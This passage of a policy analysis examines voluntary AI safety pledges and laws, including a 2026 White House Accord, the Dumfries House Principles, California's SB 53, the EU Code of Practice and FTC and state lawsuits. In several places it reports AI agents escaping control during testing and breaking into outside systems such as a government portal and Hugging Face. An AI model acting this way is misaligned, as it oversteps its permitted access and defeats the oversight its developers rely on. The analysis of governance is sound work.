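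The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested only what a written code adds to a general statement. Participants read the code without promising to follow it. A person who signs a pledge might take it more seriously, though people in India signed theirs in a few minutes for a badge. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The paper cites six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect.

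None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have built the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to notorious cases may work better than a code. However, the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the questions that Indian participants answered before signing may have been more useful than the pledge itself. Murphy-Hill said that maintaining the code was "an admirable thing for ACM to do", even though his team found no effect (NC State, 2018).

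### Policies and controls

Surveys of deployers show a similar gap between principles and practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results from a survey that it ran with the consultancy McKinsey:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with no responsible-AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| Average maturity of responsible-AI practices, on a scale of 1 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
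| Organisations reporting AI incidents | 8% | 8% |
| Of those, share rating their own response "excellent" | 28% | 18% |

Although 89% of organisations had at least one policy, the average organisation was far from level 3, at which all necessary practices are in place. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that only about a third reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or control of AI agents. For nearly every kind of risk, fewer organisations were actively reducing it than considered it relevant, and the gap was widest for intellectual property and personal privacy.

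These two publications appear to describe the same survey, which McKinsey ran between December 2025 and January 2026, so neither independently confirms the other. McKinsey questioned people at about 500 organisations who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in those areas. They were largely assessing their own work, and nobody checked their answers against test logs. McKinsey also sells advice on AI. The figures on incidents are weaker still, because 8% of 500 is only about 40 organisations.

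McKinsey also found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those without one. The finding is plausible, but it doesn't show that appointing an owner improves practice. Careful companies are more likely to appoint one, and since governance is one of the five things the score covers, having an owner may raise the score directly. The number of roles specific to AI governance grew by 17% in 2025, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that responsibility has moved to them from data and analytics teams.

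Respondents also identified the rules that influenced their practices, most often the EU's privacy law (60%). New entries in 2025 included ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems (36%), and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework (33%). Stanford HAI does not highlight any summit pledge as an influence, though the survey may not have offered one as an answer.

### Why deployers are harder to check

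Twenty companies accepted the Seoul commitments, so a non-profit could check all their websites for a safety framework in an afternoon. Organisations that deploy AI are harder to check because there are far more of them, including banks, schools, hospitals and shops. The AI Pact's wider network alone has 3,265 members, most of which have made no pledge.

Deployers also publish much less than developers. A developer releases a report with a new model, and researchers can pay to use the model or sometimes download it. Nobody outside a bank can test the system that screens its loan applicants, and a rejected applicant may not know that the bank used AI. Much of deployers' AI use is also internal. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026), reporting on a separate McKinsey survey, ranks IT and knowledge management as the functions where the most organisations have scaled up AI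 agents.

It is often unclear whose practice to check. If a hospital buys a tool that misjudges which patients are urgent, the fault may lie in the model, the supplier's software or how the hospital used the tool. Stanford HAI notes that companies and their customers have not settled who should be accountable. Some investors and campaign groups are pressing for more openness, but the coalition in World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) focuses on digital technology companies.

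Reports of harm are a poor substitute for inspection. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025. About 40 of the roughly 500 organisations in McKinsey's sample reported incidents. If even a small fraction of other deployers worldwide also had one, the total would be many thousands, almost all of them never made public.

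## The White House Accord and the Dumfries House Principles of 2026

Few companies that only use AI took part in the two most recent pledges. Six developers made the White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026, and technology companies helped draft the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched in December. The Accord is a short list of things that each company will set up, most of which have had dates since 3 December. The Principles cover much more but have no dates.

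### One document, two titles

Trump signed the Accord on 29 September, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* and Duball. Trump posted it on Truth Social as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and the White House used that name on X.

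"Super intelligence" here just means AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump told federal agencies to use the new term on the same day. It describes the document as two pages long, while the law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as one page because the second holds only signatures.

### The four layers

Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

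1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
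4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Large listed companies already handle their accounts in much this way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the books and a board committee oversees the process. But American law also sets detailed rules for financial audits, such as limiting what else an auditor may sell to a company it audits and requiring listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion. The six companies adopted the structure without any such rules.

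The first layer's most useful feature is that it covers training. In the 2026 incidents, models broke into outside systems during tests and training runs, before release. Infosecurity Magazine links the wording on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

The Accord contains no risk thresholds. It also contains no promise to stop, unlike the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had accepted. The Accord does not cancel that earlier promise.

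The Accord also leaves out the slowdown that Amodei had called for earlier in September. It opens by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to Freedom Bunker, Huang had made a similar argument at the King's first meeting that month, saying that safe deployment was each company's responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause. Amodei and Huang both signed the Accord, but its text is closer to Huang's position on this point.

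### The dates added in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines. CNA and Sputnik quote different parts of the White House statement. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) has the fuller quotation on technical controls.

| What each company is to do | By when | Reported wording |
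|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for its internal controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

The first four are firm promises, although the third is only a promise to announce a plan. A company can keep it on 31 December by publishing a timeline that runs to 2028. The fifth is looser, because a company whose committee has not met by 1 February can truthfully say that it aimed to hold the meeting. The loose wording applies only to the date of the committee's review, since the companies had promised in September, without qualification, to designate such a committee.

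Some coverage made these promises sound firmer than they are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" and lists the board committees as due by 31 January. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), more accurately describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord".

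Each company will hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess, and the technical controls may come much later. An auditor hired early could help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own. If so, the auditor could only check a company against standards the company wrote, a weakness that Responsible Care's certifiers may have shared.

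Two words changed between September and December, at least in the quoted passages. The auditor had to be "independent" in September but only "external" in December. Models were not to access systems in "unintended" ways in September, and in "unexpected" ways in December. The drafters may have meant nothing by either change, but a company that has already caught its agents breaking into outside systems could argue that another break-in, though unintended, was not unexpected and so fell outside the December wording.

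### What the auditor may see, publish and stop

The signers left the most important details of the audit undefined.

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, which could compromise the auditor's independence. Nothing prevents a company from choosing a consultancy that also sells it other services, or a testing firm that gets most of its income from that company.

The companies did not specify whether the auditor can examine unreleased models, see records of training runs or test a model with its safeguards off. An auditor who saw only the public product could not have found the gap in monitoring that METR and Redwood Research found inside OpenAI.

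The four layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but no company promised to publish an audit report, a summary or the auditor's name. If none of this is published, the public will have to rely on the company's word that the audit went well, leaving it in roughly the same position as before.

The text requires the board committee to ensure that the company fixes problems an auditor reports, but it sets no deadline and does not require the company to delay a launch. Suppose an auditor finds in March, a week before a planned model launch, that the company's monitoring misses a whole class of agent behaviour. A determined committee could still insist on a delay, but a weaker one could allow the release and ask for a fix by summer.

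The companies also did not define a frontier model or specify which issues they must fix. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord is meant to cover companies "training and deploying frontier models", and that far more companies deploy models than train them. The law firm leaves open whether deployers will adopt it. The word "and" suggests that the drafters meant companies that do both, which would exclude a hospital or bank that uses someone else's model.

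### What follows from a missed deadline

The Accord specifies no consequences for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. LaCasse reports that the repercussions, if any, for a company that misses the December and January deadlines are unknown.

The companies do have an official audience in the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October and that met them in December. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure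 to take responsibility will not be tolerated", reports Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

That warning came without a stated penalty, but Ferguson's presence may matter because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a case, while one that admitted it had missed the deadline probably would not.

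The force also has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is due between 1 February and about the middle of that month, depending on whether the count starts with Trump's announcement or the adoption of the charter. Either way, it is due just after the last of the Accord's dates. The report could easily include a page listing whom each company had hired and which committees had met, but that isn't part of the force's task as Crowell & Moring describe it.

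The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and keeping this promise may carry their greatest risk of a lawsuit. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break competition law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### What the companies already had

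Some of the Accord describes existing practice. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood examine its systems, and Anthropic's policy provided for outside review of its risk reports. For these two companies, hiring an auditor in December would be a small step beyond what they were already doing.

The pledge could change more at the other companies. An auditor with real access would be a clear reversal for xAI, which had dropped its commitment to outside tests of its safeguards. A named auditor would be new for Google. The simplest way to measure the Accord's effect would be for each company to list what it had in place on 28 September, the day before the signing, and what it added afterward.

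State laws make the comparison harder. Several American states have passed AI safety rules, some of which involve audits, so a company that hires an auditor in December may be preparing for those laws. The signers wrote that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law.

### How people received the Accord

Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to audits and reviews. He is a signer, so his praise is not independent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually prefers self-regulation to new laws, offered support from outside the companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment a positive step in many ways but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

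The December follow-up strengthens the case for the Accord. Nine weeks after the signing, the host government called the companies back and set dates for their promises, which governments had not done after the 2023 White House commitments or the Seoul frameworks. The case is also stronger because most signers were chief executives, who would find it harder than policy directors to disown the promises later.

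The main objection to the Accord is that it was a response to pressure for something stronger. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes "massive global pressure" to regulate the industry, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had entered an Australian government website. Crowell & Moring note that the administration had moved in June towards government review of new models before release, and that the Accord moved away from such review. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for strong security standards for autonomous agents. In an open letter on 4 December, Bill Gates urged Congress to create a separate AI regulator and require safety disclosures.

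These critics want the government to set and check the standards. It is still unclear whether the Accord will delay that or prepare for it, and the outcome could depend on whether the auditors publish what they find. Their findings would give legislators evidence to work with, but if nothing is published, companies can still cite the audits as a reason not to legislate.

### Ten principles from a palace

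The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential discussions, and the King launched the result at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Some reports call it the "Machina Carta". Newsit's *Δέκα αρχές για να μείνει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* and Flash.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος εξέδωσε τη «Machina Carta»*, two Greek reports, summarise all ten:

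1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Developing the most advanced systems calls for prudence.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power brings responsibility, and those who have it must answer for how they use it.
5. People must keep final responsibility for the gravest decisions.
6. The principles apply in the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
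8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI should create more opportunities for fulfilling work.
10. AI should widen access to education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

The principles are so general that a company can cite the first to justify releasing a powerful model early or the second to justify holding one back.

The full text is more specific in places. According to Freedom Bunker, it requires people to make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and a ceremonial sign-off is not enough. An insurer would clearly break this principle if its software recommended refusing treatment and an employee approved 300 refusals an hour, even though the company could claim that a human made each decision. An inspector with access to the insurer's records could prove the violation, so this principle is one of the few in the text that somebody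 could test.

The Dumfries House Principles also cover deployers, which the Accord largely does not. The National reports that under the Principles, developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That is a sensible starting point when a hospital buys a faulty tool, but "proportionate" leaves the division of blame to be argued case by case.

The Dumfries House Principles rely mostly on governments to address severe risks. They say that red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. Companies had already promised in Seoul to set such limits themselves, so the Principles add nothing on these risks that a developer has to do on its own.

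### Signed, agreed or helped to draft

Reports disagree about what the companies did. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories", while LBC uses the weaker "agreed". *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies. Newsit supports Freedom Bunker's claim that none of the companies signed a formal document.

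The companies most likely helped write the principles and let the organisers present them as agreeing with the text, without signing it. The best evidence is the launch announcement, which IT-Online carried in what looks like the Ditchley Foundation's own words. It says the principles "evolved through further confidential discussions" and quotes supporters, but it names no signatories and mentions no signing. Royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception, which would be an odd argument if they had signed.

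This limits what critics can hold the companies to. If an OpenAI model misled its users next year, a critic could cite OpenAI's part in drafting a principle that AI should be honest, but could not show that the company had promised to follow it. The King's guests also had less authority over models than the people who signed the Accord. OpenAI sent George Osborne, who heads its work with governments, and Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, a regional policy leader. Demis Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind but stopped running Google's AI work in August. Huang had attended in September but did not come to the launch.

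The Principles have no reporting requirement, penalty, or deadline, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow them. It is also hard to tell what any company would have to do differently to comply. Developers already described their products as safe and beneficial, and the six Accord companies had made more specific safety promises elsewhere.

### What the Principles could be for

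The organisers did not set out to create rules, so it is not quite fair to criticise them for failing to. The launch announcement describes the Principles as human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Hassabis values the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about what people want from the technology. Osborne, whose company paused its own training in September, said safety should set "the pace of progress", which is a stronger statement than most of the ten principles.

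Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the Principles but wrote that engineers now have to put them into practice. To him, that means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring systems as they change, and being able to step in when something goes wrong. If companies published that information for each product, outsiders could check whether they were following the seventh principle.

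The King said that the Principles could never be "the final word". They will most likely serve as a source of shared language for the agreement the British government wants next.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify his AI compact at the Manchester summit in November 2027, at the end of Britain's presidency, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The National reports that he will outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December, and that the government wants a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

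An agreement among all G20 members would be quite different from one among a coalition of the willing. It would include both the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, but it would need the consent of an American administration that has rejected global governance of AI and, as Sputnik notes, believes that it cannot let China take the lead. G20 leaders usually issue political declarations, so unless Burnham obtains a treaty, "ratify" may mean only endorsing a non-binding text, as governments did in New Delhi.

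A coalition could agree on firmer terms because reluctant governments would stay out. Without the United States, though, it would have no authority over the six companies that signed the Accord except for what they do in member countries, such as Google DeepMind's work in London. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI argues that Britain's advantage is that it is not competing with the two leading powers. That helps it bring people together, as the King did, but not compel them. The coalition's members could set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but each would need a law to do so.

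## Which promises became law

A coalition that set conditions for selling AI would need laws to enforce them, and a few such laws already exist. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework and follow it, and this promise has gone furthest into law. California has required its largest developers to do this since 1 January 2026. The EU achieves a similar result through its AI Act and a Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

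### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the smaller successor to State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on making companies publish information rather than telling them how to build models.

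California's frontier AI law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. That requirement probably exempts several Seoul signatories, such as the start-up Magic, and covers companies that never signed but meet both thresholds.

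A covered company must describe in its framework how it sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards and takes account of national and international standards. It must review the framework every year and publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, written for companies' lawyers, counts ten subjects that the framework must cover and notes that a company must report major changes to it within 30 days. The company must also publish its reasons for the changes. This gives legal force to the Seoul promise that xAI and Google DeepMind appear to have neglected when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

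Every three months, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The change matters because OpenAI's agents did their damage in 2026 from inside the company's own tests and training runs.

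Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents broke into the company without hurting anyone. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the attack fell short of the law's threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The legislature had narrowed it during drafting so that certain kinds of incident counted only if they caused actual harm. The attack was a serious warning, but the law was written with worse events in mind. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event.

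The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The legislature had cut this maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company that has to publish a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

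The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the duties another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It gives the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which enforces the rules. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to reduce the risks. Mistral AI signed the Code but had published no framework after Seoul, so the AI Office may hold a Mistral framework that the public cannot read.

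The Code is stricter than California's law on incident reporting. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government about its agent's visit to the Medicare portal, though it is arguable whether that visit would have counted as serious.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 20 companies that signed | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework duty only above $500 million in revenue | Providers in the EU market, normally above 10^25 operations |
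| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Who checks | Nobody | State attorney general | AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models |
| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since 2 August 2026, and only for breaking the Act, not the Code. A signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its easiest way of showing compliance, but to fine it the Commission would have to establish which duty in the Act it had broken.

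### What counts as breaking your own framework

California went further than Europe by making it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation "remains legally unclear".

A company cannot break a commitment that leaves the choice to the company. xAI writes that it "may" shut a system down, so it complies with its framework whether or not it does. If a company promises to test a model every three months, a missed test is a breach on a known date. Most of the frameworks are closer to the first example, so the attorney general would often have to argue about what a framework's writers meant by a word like "sufficient".

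The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories. It claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that risk level against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Both readings may be defensible, but if courts accept a company's own reading whenever its framework is ambiguous, vague drafting will protect companies better than clear drafting. No announced case has followed.

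It can also be unclear which document is the legally required framework. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for California's SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy would therefore not seem to break SB 53, even though that is the policy people mean when they talk about Anthropic's commitments.

A company has 30 days after a major change to its framework to publish the new version. If it relaxed a safeguard on 1 March, released a model on 5 March and published the revised framework on 30 March, the public would still have been reading the old promise on the day of the release. The company could say that it had complied with the framework in force at the time. A court might not accept this argument, which nobody has yet tested in court.

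The law also forbids false statements about compliance, but exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is a sensible protection for honest mistakes, and a company that mistakenly says it is following its own rules can still be penalized for breaking them.

### Does the law make companies promise less?

There is a good argument that a law like SB 53 makes frameworks worse. It punishes a company for breaking its own promises but sets no minimum standard for them. A developer that writes "we will not release a model above this threshold" risks a fine every time it reaches the threshold, so its lawyers, who will now read every draft, will prefer "we will consider appropriate measures", which carries no such risk. Companies might also stop publishing ambitious goals that they expect to miss sometimes, although these goals are useful to researchers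 and rivals even when missed.

The evidence that these laws led companies to weaken their voluntary commitments is suggestive at most. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the reasons it gave were about competitors. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The laws could still have influenced them, because the bill was already well advanced and the European duties had just begun. Anthropic's two documents are the clearest sign of legal caution, but the company kept the voluntary one.

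The firm promises that lawyers might delete once they became binding gave outsiders little to rely on, because a company could drop them overnight without penalty. Stelling and colleagues conclude that today's frameworks work better as tools for managing risk inside a company than as a means of holding it to account. The documents they studied were written almost entirely without legal pressure, so that pressure cannot explain most of the vagueness. There is also some evidence that legal pressure leads to fuller frameworks, since the Future of Life Institute found that the leading Western developers published or updated fuller ones as the legal deadlines approached.

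I think the argument about caution is mostly right about SB 53 and mostly wrong about the European Code. The Code prescribes the steps a framework must contain, so a signatory that writes an empty framework has already fallen short. SB 53 prescribes only the subjects, and a company can cover a subject in a sentence. The obvious fix in California would be to set minimum content, and the state may be moving that way. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

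### Auditors, and New York

Neither SB 53 nor the Code makes every developer hire an outside auditor. Wiener left SB 1047's section on third-party audits out of SB 53. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he predicted such provisions could return under the state's next governor.

Legislators in several places have since taken up audits. Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits of developers, while two California bills focus more on who would do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405, in its original form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state from 1 January 2027 and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards by the start of October 2026, according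 to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, which does not name them.

A public register of auditors, with rules of conduct, would also let outsiders check whether the auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord are listed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration starts in November 2026. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom calling his law a blueprint for other states, and New York has broadly followed it.

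On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state regulation of AI in favour of a single national policy. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but Congress could still override them. California's attorney general says he has already opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation.

### What the hosts made binding

| Host | Event | Binding rule on AI companies | Does it cover severe risk? |
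|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Bletchley Park, 2023 | No law on frontier models | No |
| South Korea | Seoul, 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Yes, for models above 10^26 operations |
| France | Paris, 2025 | EU AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Yes |
| India | New Delhi, 2026 | Labelling rule, in force since 20 February 2026 | No |
| United States | Washington, 2023 and 2026 | No federal law on frontier models; state laws in California and New York | Yes, in the states |

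Under South Korea's act, developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act is the only national law in the table that a host country passed after its summit and that covers the summit's main subject.

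Even South Korea's AI law may not be a result of the Seoul summit, because Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years. The EU's AI Act entered into force six months before the Paris summit, and India's labelling rule also came before the New Delhi promises. Britain, which started the summit series, has legislated least.

The pledges' influence is easier to see in what the laws say. Companies had already published frameworks that legislators could copy, and Stelling and colleagues describe the new laws as drawing on them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks date from before the Seoul summit, so a law might have copied them anyway, but the summit had turned a practice of three companies into one that a legislator could call standard.

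### When a broken promise is a deception

A company can also be held responsible for a broken promise where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

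A voluntary promise can become enforceable, as privacy policies did in the United States. Most American companies had no general duty to publish one, but once they did, the FTC could act against those that broke it. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and accepted an order governing its conduct, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so fines typically come only after the company breaks an order.

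The test is harder to apply to a summit pledge, because a company makes the pledge to governments and could argue that no customer chose its chatbot on the basis of what it signed in Seoul. That argument would be weaker if the company had repeated the pledge on its website or in sales material to banks and hospitals. A claim about current practice, such as "we monitor every training run", is false on any day that a run goes unmonitored, but a promise about future work, such as "we will work towards better monitoring", is hard to prove false. Deception law therefore has the same weakness as SB 53, which is that companies with the vaguest statements face the least legal risk.

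The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency had opened the inquiry in the summer. The inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

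On 14 October the agency sent both companies subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, describes requests for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials, which matter most for pledges because a deception case compares what a company told people with what it did. A source also told Axios that the FTC planned to seek testimony from top executives. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that as of 1 October the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. No complaint or settlement seems to have followed by early December.

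### The cases so far

The states have moved faster. On 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's court. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These cases are about a product and its advertising, and do not depend on any summit promise.

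California Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI by the start of October, and on 16 November he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI "assured the public" that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If Bonta can prove that, he does not need to show that OpenAI broke its framework.

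OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has published since July (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). This is a fair complaint about who gets sued. There is also an awkward incentive, because much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and a rival that had looked less carefully would have had less to report. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

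Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count far more violations than that. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, the sum of small penalties for a very large number of violations.

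Four days before Bonta sued, a group of campaign organisations including Public Citizen filed a similar suit in San Francisco against five of the six companies that signed the White House Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs xAI. SB 53 does not let private parties sue over noncompliance, so Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the older statute and asks for court orders rather than damages. Private plaintiffs under that statute must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaigners.

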